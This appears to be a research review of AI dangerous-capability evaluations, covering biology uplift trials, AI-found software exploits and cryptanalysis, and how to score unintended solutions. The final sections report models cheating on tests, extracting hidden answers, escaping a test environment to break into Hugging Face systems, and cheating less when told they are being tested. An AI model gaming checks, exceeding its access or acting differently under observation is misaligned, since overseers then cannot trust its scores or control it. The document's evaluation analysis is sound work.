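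The reanalysis, by Rodriguez and colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. The researchers therefore think a new trial could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable for the computer steps, but the reanalysis did not test it in the laboratory, where people with better advice might still fail at the next stage.

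One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), calls for new trials about every six months. Four new frontier models appeared while this one was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and the organiser thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. It covered only one threat model, in which a novice learns to do the laboratory work. It did not measure how much AI would help a team of experts with a new design, and a trial of that would be harder to run.

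The result still changed some expert opinions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's predictions. They also predicted that if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They therefore expected even a large gain in laboratory skill to raise risk by a smaller factor, presumably because other obstacles would remain.

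### The dispute over tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people find hard to put into words and usually learn by practice, such as telling by eye that something has gone wrong. If dangerous biological work depends on tacit knowledge, a model that supplies only words may not help a novice much.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments have relied too heavily on this barrier and created a false sense of security. They think words can convey most of what a motivated person needs. They discuss a Norwegian extremist who did complex chemical work to make an explosive, and past efforts to write down laboratory procedures that people supposedly could not learn from text. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a virus.

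The conversations show what models could explain to two specialists who knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer. Novices in the 2025 trial had newer models and often received bad advice without noticing. The models' mistakes in the trial, though, were in explicit knowledge, and a better model can correct mistakes of that kind. The trial therefore weakens Brent and McKelvey's claim about the models of the time, but it gives little reason to rely on tacit knowledge as a lasting barrier.

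Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of biological weapons programmes, makes the opposing case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Experts have predicted since the 1980s that successive new technologies would make such weapons easy to produce, and Ouagrham-Gormley argues that they keep overrating written information. In one Soviet programme, a factory took five years to produce a weapon despite receiving detailed instructions and samples from the institute that had designed it. The factory's staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years of experiments.

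On this account, some tacit knowledge is spread across a team or organisation, so no single member has all of it and it can disappear when the team breaks up. Designing a biological agent is only the first of several stages, each needing different skills, so a trial or an AI test that covers one stage could exaggerate the danger.

The historical record supports Ouagrham-Gormley's account of how hard it was for a state to move a complex process to a new factory, but that lesson may not apply to a smaller group with a simpler aim. The historical programmes also had no AI system that could answer questions at every step, so they cannot show how much of the lost knowledge such a system might replace.

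Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, make the argument easier to assess by breaking tacit knowledge into separate skills. They estimate how long a beginner needs to learn each one:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in the right order and on time | Weeks to months |
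| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Working out why something failed in a way nobody has documented | Years |

These are estimates by scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The trial's results fit the first row quite well, since many beginners learned to grow cells within eight weeks. They also fit the idea that whole procedures are much harder than single techniques, since few people completed all the central tasks.

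Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a barrier to acquiring expertise, but they argue that a person might cause harm without acquiring that expertise. Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that unexpected problems are normal in this kind of work, so somebody has to be able to solve them. They disagree about which skills are necessary to cause harm, and showing that a particular skill takes years to learn would not settle that disagreement.

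### Necessary steps and laboratory habits

The National Academies point out that a biological threat becomes real only when someone produces a physical agent, so every route must include that step. Access to physical materials is therefore a better place to look for a limit than any particular human skill.

It is less clear that the person who wants the result needs laboratory skill. Scientists in Shanghai have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people built and configured it, prepared and restocked its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some results. AutoDNA has worked only with DNA and similar molecules, not with living cells. The work still required human skill, but the people who ran the laboratory could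 supply it instead of the person who made the request.

The evidence so far suggests the following division:

| Limit | Is it a necessary step? |
|---|---|
| Producing a physical agent | Yes, for any biological harm |
| Obtaining suitable materials | Yes, though not necessarily the same materials or suppliers each time |
| Testing a new design | Largely, with current tools; better predictions would reduce the need |
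| Having data to learn from | Yes for systems like AlphaFold, but which data they need may change |
| Understanding why a design works | No; current models can design without explaining |
| Years of practice by the person who wants the result | Probably not, if other people or machines can do the work |
| The shared knowledge of a large team | Important in state programmes; uncertain elsewhere |

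The first two limits are physical, which makes them the strongest basis for an inability argument. A developer cannot establish them by testing the model alone, because they depend on the world outside it. The developer has to show that materials and facilities are hard to obtain and will remain so while people use the model.

Evaluators can easily mistake the limits further down the table for necessary steps. An uplift trial in which novices do all the work by hand tests only one route. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not apply once people can connect AI models to tools that automate laboratory work. If that became cheap and common, AI could make a physical task easier even if novices' manual skills did not improve.

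OpenAI has started to test for this possibility. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that the safety report for OpenAI's newest models includes an outside evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow a model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms. Another test, EUREKA-Bench, asks a model to invent new computational methods for predicting, for example, how stable a protein is. OpenAI runs this test because it thinks scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are "hard to anticipate".

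EUREKA-Bench scores how well a method works separately from how new it is. A model can therefore do well with a method that no biologist would have chosen, and evaluators can distinguish that method from one that is new but ineffective. But the test covers only predictions made on a computer, which are quick and cheap to check.

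## Are AI-found software exploits a new kind of attack or the old kind at larger scale?

A computer can also often check within seconds whether a software attack works. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind judged that AI mainly added speed and scale to attacks that people already knew how to carry out. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 International AI Safety Report treated AI cyber risk as largely hypothetical, while the 2026 edition described real incidents.

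An attack could be new because it uses a weakness that people would not have thought to look for, or it could consist of familiar steps that nobody had the time or money to carry out. Evaluators can miss both kinds if they judge danger by the time and money a human attacker would need. To catch the first kind they need to find unfamiliar ideas, but for the second they only need to work out how much time and money the familiar steps take now.

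### Claude Mythos Preview

An attacker usually has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner does not want. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said was much better at both. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking. The company withheld the model from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to roughly 50 organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

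Anthropic's main claims, as listed in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026), were that its model had found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, and had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most worried that the model could combine several partial exploits into a complete attack.

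The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. It succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

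The model never finished Cooling Tower, a second simulation that involves industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show a weakness with industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the simulation's ordinary computer network. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the company network simulation in six of ten.

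These networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. Bowley calculated from the April results, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, that a human expert would do the job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. But that comparison depends heavily on the success rate. An attacker who succeeds three times in ten needs 3.3 attempts per success on average, while one who succeeds six times in ten needs 1.7. If each attempt cost the same, the newer version halved the cost of a success within about a month.

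### How large was the jump?

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models roughly equal, but they had often used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

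One of the benchmarks is the set of simulated whole attacks on which Gemini 3 Pro scored zero in November 2025. Within months, Mythos Preview had completed 29.2 per cent of its runs. Its successor, Mythos 5, completed 36.7 per cent. Google may well have been right that its own model was below the dangerous level, but the zero did not show that such attacks were far beyond AI in general.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so organisations may have found more flaws partly because they searched more. The security start-up AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised, though recognising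 a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this part of the work were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious. The model can often confirm that a flaw is real by writing an exploit for it, so people don't have to check. This also makes much larger searches practical, since a security team can handle only so many unconfirmed reports.

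### Do models look where people would look?

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, argues that Mythos Preview finds the same kinds of flaws as people. One Firefox release fixed 271 flaws that an early version of the model had identified. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that Mozilla has seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and no kind of flaw that people can find but the model cannot. Mozilla doubts that future models will find kinds of flaws that people cannot understand, because people designed software like Firefox in separate parts so that they could reason about it. On this view, the model mainly makes expert work cheaper and more plentiful.

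Mozilla's staff know Firefox well, so their judgment deserves considerable weight, but they were judging flaws that the model had already found. Like the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, an expert might understand a discovery afterwards without having thought to look for it. Mozilla also warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, which would weaken its argument.

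Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, directly compared the ordinary software bugs that AI and people find. They took 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They had ten AI models search the old versions, and no model found more than 21 per cent of the 2,457 bugs.

Most of the models' other reports also described real bugs. A panel of AI judges confirmed 84 per cent of a sample, and a human grader mostly agreed with the panel. At the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the real bugs the models reported would still be unfixed in ten years. Compared with the maintainers' fixes, the models' reports included a larger share of local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons (19 per cent, compared with 10 per cent), and a smaller share of failures to handle some form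 of input that the program was supposed to accept (8 per cent, compared with 18 per cent).

People and AI also tend to discover bugs in different ways. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of open-source bug reports, found that 51.5 per cent of the bugs AI discovered were identified by reading source code, compared with 5.6 per cent of those reported without AI. About two-thirds of the reports made without AI came from people who ran into a problem while using the software.

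These findings are compatible with Mozilla's, because elite security researchers also find flaws by reading code, and *PROBE* did not focus on security flaws. But the findings do show that the bugs people usually fix are a poor guide to the ones AI will find. An evaluator who built a test from past fixes would miss most of what these models can do.

AI also does best where a computer can check the answer. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, notes that AI most easily finds mistakes in how a program handles memory, because these mistakes crash the program or trigger an automatic detector. It is harder to confirm that a program lets someone see a file they shouldn't, because that requires knowing what the designers intended. A person might find this second kind of flaw easier, so a test that ranks flaws by human difficulty could put them in the wrong order for AI.

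### The HAWK signature scheme

Cryptographers publish the attacks they try, including those that fail, so it is easier to tell whether an AI system's idea was new. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Its designers wanted it to withstand attacks by quantum computers and had entered it in a US government competition to choose new standards. It had survived two years of expert review.

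In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The Anthropic researcher supervising it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected computation from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions were still impractical to attack, and nobody had put HAWK into use. Its designers withdrew it from the competition the next day.

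HAWK's security rests on a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with very many dimensions. The scheme starts with an orderly lattice and disguises it. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in such a lattice could mount an attack. They did not know whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that could be found efficiently, but Mythos Preview found one. Straznickas and Weis (2026) explain that the rest of the attack uses published methods, including one by Léo Ducas, who helped design HAWK, and another by Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles.

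Van Gent and Pulles had already been working towards an attack. Van Gent says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that, in hindsight, only "one modest step" was missing. Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction. A person reached similar results later the same week, though an attack may be easier to find once people know that one exists.

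*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, agrees that the attack used well-known tools and no fundamentally new mathematics. The cryptographer finds this more worrying, because AI is well suited to applying known tools thoroughly. AI also has plenty left to examine, since too few people have studied the problems behind this kind of cryptography for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

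The HAWK attack is therefore better evidence that AI can find what experts have overlooked than that it can invent a new kind of attack. But an overlooked idea can be just as serious for an evaluator. In 60 hours, one model found an attack that needed much less computation, after two years of expert review that people had reasonably treated as evidence that no such attack would be easy to find.

Chance may have played a part. Two of the AI agents working on HAWK investigated the key idea. The first rejected it as infeasible, but the second carried on and found a way to make it work. If Anthropic had run only the first agent, it might have concluded that the model could not find the attack.

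Anthropic's second result shows that a model can also share people's pessimism about finding new attacks. The researcher asked for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model at first refused to try, on the grounds that AES was the most heavily studied cipher in existence. After several messages telling it to look for new ideas, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack is still far too slow to use and is, according to the blog post, a small increment in knowledge. An evaluator who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failure caused more by the model's pessimism than by a lack of ability.

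### When the published method is not needed

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models 191 cryptographic schemes to attack and counted any attack that worked. Most of the schemes came from past US standards competitions, but one of the others was AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. Cryptographers had published an efficient attack on AIMer in May 2026, after the models' training data ended, so the models probably could not have remembered that attack.

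The researchers varied how much data the attacker could collect. When data were plentiful, four of the six models recovered the secret by a simpler method than the paper's main one. Two of them used a trick that is not in the paper and needed only about 24 samples, compared with about 109 for the paper's own simple method. No model ever reproduced the paper's main method, so a test that required it would have given all six models zero, even though four of them could recover the secret.

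Every model failed with only 15 or 11 samples, which were too few for any of the simpler methods but enough for the published one. The specialists' method was therefore unnecessary in the easier versions of the task but, as far as anyone knows, necessary in the hardest ones. An evaluator would have had to test both easier and harder versions to learn this.

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a model the published paper on each scheme. The papers helped more on some schemes than others, mostly by pointing the model towards an attack it could complete. But on one scheme, the model followed the paper to a resource-intensive attack and missed one that needed far fewer resources, which it had found without the paper. Josh Clymer had warned that human demonstrations could hide a model's ability in this way, and this single case shows that it can happen in practice.

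The models also broke 14 full-strength schemes for which the researchers knew of no published attack fast enough to run. In ten, the weakness was a programming mistake in the sample code, and in two others, the designers' instructions were incomplete. Only two had flaws in the design itself, both apparently new to the literature. One came from careless handling of empty messages, and the other exposed an error in a published proof of the scheme's security. Specialists can easily understand both flaws, which again suggests that the models found something people had overlooked.

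### Many weak attempts

A human-anchored test can fail even when the model has no new ideas. Suppose a programmer asks a weak model to write a program that gives the date of Easter in any year, then uses a script to check the program's answers against a table of correct dates that the model cannot see. Only 2 per cent of the model's attempts are correct.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

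1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one correct program |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

On METR's scale, which is based on a 50% success rate, a task that a model completes once in 50 tries would be well beyond it. Yet 35 attempts are enough to give the model an even chance of succeeding at least once, and 200 make a success almost certain. If attempts are cheap, the person running the model has no reason to care that most of them fail.

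The calculation assumes that a reliable automatic check can pick out the successes. Without one, the programmer would have to look through 200 programs to find about four good ones. Even a check that wrongly accepts only 1 per cent of incorrect programs will pass about two bad programs along with the four good ones.

It also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the programmer has many such tasks, and the model misunderstands half of them, so every attempt at those fails. On the other half, it succeeds 4 per cent of the time. The average is still 2 per cent, but after 200 attempts the chance of success on a randomly chosen task is only 50 per cent, and further attempts hardly raise it.

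Real attempts are not fully independent. Paina and colleagues compared repeated runs of one model and found that, within the same type of bug, the runs overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, say that weaker models can get stuck finding the same flaw repeatedly. In their test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, a small model trained for security work found 55 different flaws, compared with 36 for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same number of runs. The small model also kept finding new flaws as they ran it more times.

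Larger budgets still make a considerable difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures budgets in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's cyber tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. No model finished the simulated attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' time horizon at 80 per cent reliability rose from roughly two hours to 14. At the lower limit, these models had looked unable to do half a day's expert work because they ran out of tokens.

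The formula explains only part of this increase, because a model can also use a larger budget to make one long attempt, correcting its mistakes as it goes. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks, up from 42. On the harder schemes, it had usually found the weakness within two hours and needed the rest of the time to build or run the attack. AISI finds that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, as in programming and hacking. On a set of health questions, the models stopped improving within their usual budgets.

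Evaluators can allow for repeated attempts by making many themselves, as Google did when it gave Gemini 3 Pro up to 75 attempts at each exercise. But an attacker may be able to make more. Suppose each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of success. An evaluator who tries 75 times has a 93 per cent chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries 3,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of at least one. The evaluator's result therefore does not support an inability argument, even though the test used the right task.

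### Which human costs still limit attackers?

Most of the attacks disclosed so far use familiar methods on a scale that human attackers could not have managed. The early 2025 judgment was therefore largely right about the kind of attack to expect, but it is no longer reassuring. Three assumptions about the human effort that attacks require now look unsafe.

The first assumption is that software or cryptography that has survived years of expert review is unlikely to contain flaws that an attacker could find cheaply. HAWK and the old flaw in OpenBSD are counterexamples. Curl's case suggests that the assumption may hold again once defenders have searched the same code with AI.

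Evaluators also can't assume that a shortage of skilled people will keep limiting exploit writing. Epoch AI's index supports this more clearly than it supports any claim about finding flaws. A complex attack may not need a team, either. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out that successful attacks have often required several specialists, whereas one AI system can cover many specialisms. In AISI's simulations, a model carried out long attacks by itself, at least against undefended networks.

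The evidence has not disproved the assumption that a defended network is hard to attack. Repeated failures on such a network may alert the defenders, so the formula applies much better to finding flaws in a private copy of a program than to a whole intrusion. AISI plans to add active defenders to its simulations, which should show how much difference defenders make.

Checking is also still slow when a computer cannot do it. Mythos Preview took about a week to find its attack on the weakened version of AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. In such cases, more attempts can just give people more to check.

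Finally, finding flaws more easily has not yet led to more attacks on the software that Glasswing protects. Mosk compared the companies in the programme with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic bars from using its models. The Glasswing companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, and the number exploited did not change. But Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, so this result cannot show what would happen if attackers had equal access.

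## How should a test score a solution its designers did not foresee?

Suppose the child in the biscuit example drops the parents' test jar on the floor, and the lid comes off. The parents wanted to know whether the child could prise off a lid, so they might record a failure. But dropping the real tin would open it too. Now suppose instead that the parents forgot to press the lid down, and the child lifts it off. The child has passed, but the lid on the real tin is tight, so the parents still don't know whether the biscuits are safe.

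Both are *unintended solutions*, ways of passing a test that its designers did not foresee or did not want. When AI systems find them, researchers usually call it "reward hacking" or cheating. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear examples of AI systems trying to cheat on its tasks to get impossibly high scores. Evaluators will miss some real capabilities if they reject every unintended solution, and will credit models with capabilities they don't have if they accept them all.

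### Three ways to count the same run

METR faces this problem whenever it measures a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff flag others by hand. Several people then review these runs, and METR changes the scores where necessary. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task forbids. It normally counts a run that involves cheating as a failure.

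A model's score can depend heavily on that rule. In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at a task that takes people 16 hours. Without cheating, it succeeds twice and fails three times. In the other five attempts, it cheats and succeeds.

| Cheating runs | Success rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 2 of 10 (20%) | How often did the model do the task as intended? |
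| Count as successes | 7 of 10 (70%) | How often did it pass by any means? |
| Left out | 2 of 5 (40%) | How often did it succeed when it did not cheat? |

Evaluators may also want to know how often the model would have succeeded if it had been unable to cheat. That rate is between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on how many of the five cheating runs would have succeeded without cheating. Leaving those runs out gives 40 per cent, which is right only if they would have succeeded at the same rate as the others. That figure is too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck.

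The choice has an even larger effect on a time horizon. Rearranging METR's curve gives the horizon *h* that a success rate *p* on a task of length *t* would imply:

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

With β equal to 1, a success rate of 20 per cent on the 16-hour task implies a horizon of four hours, 70 per cent implies about 37 hours, and 90 per cent implies 144 hours. METR fits its curve to all its tasks, so no single task has this much influence. But if a model cheats on many of the longest tasks, counting those runs as successes removes most of the failures that would have lowered the estimate.

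### METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol

That seems to have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates that to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval as wide as 13 to 11,400 hours because METR then had no data for several informative long tasks.

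The rule mattered less for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. According to the news site gentic.news, the model's horizon was about 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure and about 13 hours when it counted as success. That is an increase by a factor of about 2.3, compared with 24 or more for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR does not consider any of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. The highest, 270 hours, is the least informative because it depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, as The Decoder points out.

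METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion is reasonable, but the time-horizon test did little to support it, and OpenAI, which made the model, supplied the other benchmark scores. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

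Some decisions would be the same however an evaluator scored cheating. METR's sample safety policy has cyber tiers at eight and 40 hours of expert work. Those tiers apply to hacking challenges, not to METR's mixture of software tasks, but they illustrate when the scoring rule matters. All three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are above eight hours, but the model is above 40 hours only if cheating doesn't count as failure. A developer in that position would have to examine the cheating runs one by one to justify the lower level of security.

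METR's definition also covers both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids, which can matter differently for safety. Such a bug may exist only in the test, but a forbidden strategy may also work elsewhere, and an attacker has no reason to follow the instructions. METR's published examples for GPT-5.6 Sol mostly involve things that exist only in a test. In one task, the model obtained information about hidden checks on its work, and in another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. A model writing new software for someone would have no such answer to extract, so METR was right not to count these runs as evidence of programming skill. But obtaining information that someone meant to hide is a security skill, which a programming score does not measure.

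### When a pass reveals a different ability

OpenAI's 2024 report on its o1 model describes an early example, a hacking exercise in which the target computer had failed to start, so the intended solution was impossible. The model found another fault in the set-up that gave it access to the software running the exercise. It used this access to start a new copy of the target and get the answer.

Counting that run as a success would credit o1 with exploiting a weakness it never had a chance to attack, but counting it as a failure would be equally misleading because nobody could have succeeded as the designers intended. OpenAI described the run separately, and considered the behaviour benign and similar to ordinary troubleshooting, but noted that the model had gained extra resources when its goal proved impossible. That description is more useful than either score because it records an ability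 the exercise was not meant to test.

Google took a simpler approach and counted Gemini 3 Pro's two shortcuts as successes. Without them, the model would have solved nine hard exercises instead of 11, still well above its predecessors' six. The improvement therefore did not depend on the scoring rule, but readers can tell only because Google disclosed the shortcuts.

Anthropic gave an example of the opposite choice when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In a customer-service test, the model played an airline agent whose customer wanted to change a cheap ticket. The airline's rules did not allow changes to that class of ticket, and the test's designers expected the model to refuse. The model instead upgraded the ticket to a class that allowed changes, then changed the flight. The test scored this as a failure, although the solution followed the rules and gave the customer what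 they wanted. For an evaluator interested in what a model can achieve, that score was wrong. An airline that wanted to prevent such changes would have learned that its rules had a gap.

In a more serious case, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment, broken into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat, according to CSIS. Any score the models earned with that information is not a valid measure of how well they could do the exercise. But the models also showed hacking ability that the task did not measure, and breaking into another company's real systems is stronger evidence of that ability than a high score would have been.

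If evaluators had recorded only a pass, they would have overstated what the exercise showed, and if they had recorded only a failure, they would have hidden a successful attack. They need to cancel the score and report the break-in as a separate finding. The break-in sets a lower bound on what the models can do. CSIS adds that the incident involved misalignment as well as capability, since the models pursued their goal in a way nobody had intended. No capability score would record that misalignment.

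### Shortcuts that work only in the test

A test can also make a model look more capable than it is. The simplest cause is a leaked answer. About 15 per cent of the tasks in METR's collection are public, so a model might have seen solutions to them during training. To check, METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons without the public tasks. Most of the horizons at 50 per cent reliability hardly changed, but the one for Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40 per cent.

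METR traced the fall to the model's high scores on RE-Bench and thought those scores seemed legitimate. The model may just have been unusually good at the tasks METR had removed, although a fall that large looks like a sign of leaked answers. Removing suspect tasks can correct an overestimate or create an underestimate, and the new figure alone is not enough to tell which has happened. Testing the model on fresh tasks of the same kind would be more informative.

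A weak checker can cause the same problem without any leak. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a flawed task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a collection of tests for AI agents. The task was to make a program faster, but the checker timed only one part of it. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the timed part and tailored its program to the examples used in the test. A user would have to wait for the whole program to finish and might see little improvement on other data.

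Many checkers test only whether a program gives the right outputs, so a program can pass and still be hard to read, badly documented or likely to break when somebody changes it. METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. This gap can arise even if the agents aren't trying to cheat, because the tests cover only part of what a user would want.

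This last kind of overestimate is often smaller for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker might accept ugly, undocumented code that works once. Evaluators should base their standard of success on the harm they are worried about, even if that standard would be too lenient for an employer.

### Three questions about a shortcut

An evaluator who finds an unintended solution can begin by asking whether the same kind of shortcut would exist outside the test. The fault that o1 used belonged to one exercise, but real networks also contain misconfigured software. By contrast, a file containing the expected answers usually exists only because someone is running a test.

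Designers can then ask whether the shortcut serves the same goal as the intended solution. In a hacking exercise, the hidden text stands in for something an attacker would want, such as confidential data. Taking control of the machine that holds the text would also help a real attacker, but copying the text from an answer sheet would not. The goal has to be specific. The Q*bert bug, for example, would count as a solution if the goal were to get a high score, but not if it were to complete the game's levels.

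Finally, the evaluator can repair the flaw and run the test again. In the invented example, the honest success rate was somewhere between 20 and 70 per cent. If the model succeeds on about 60 per cent of new attempts after the repair, it hardly needed the shortcut, and counting cheating as failure badly underestimated it. If it succeeds on about 20 per cent, the strict count was about right. Ten attempts would be too few to tell these cases apart reliably, and reviewers would need to check that the model had not found another flaw.

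Evaluators cannot answer the other two questions by repeating the test. If a model succeeds by exploiting a fault that is common in real networks, then fails after evaluators repair it, the earlier success still matters because many attackers would find the fault unrepaired.

| Unintended solution | Would it exist outside the test? | Does it serve the same goal? | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
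| Extracting code that describes the expected answer | No | No | Count as failure, repair and repeat |
| Doing work outside the timed part of a program | Yes, but with little benefit | No | Count as failure, repair and repeat |
| Upgrading a ticket so as to change it | Yes, under the same rules | Yes, for the customer | Count as success |
| Using a fault in the set-up of a hacking exercise | Similar faults would | Yes, if it gives control of the target | Report separately, repair and repeat |
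| Breaking into real systems for test answers | Yes | The break-in does, the answers do not | Cancel the score and report the break-in |

Some cases will remain doubtful, especially when evaluators don't know how common a fault is in practice. They can then publish the result under both rules, as METR did, and describe the shortcut in general terms. A developer making an inability argument should use the higher figure unless it can show that the shortcuts would be useless outside the test. Otherwise it assumes that an attacker would solve the problem the way the designers intended.

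### When models stop cheating in tests

All this depends on evaluators noticing unintended solutions, which may be getting harder. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The tasks in peralice's own unfinished benchmark include tempting shortcuts. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on it, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30 per cent.

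But Fable 5.2 took the shortcut less often when told it was being tested. On one task, its rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and used a single, rather artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

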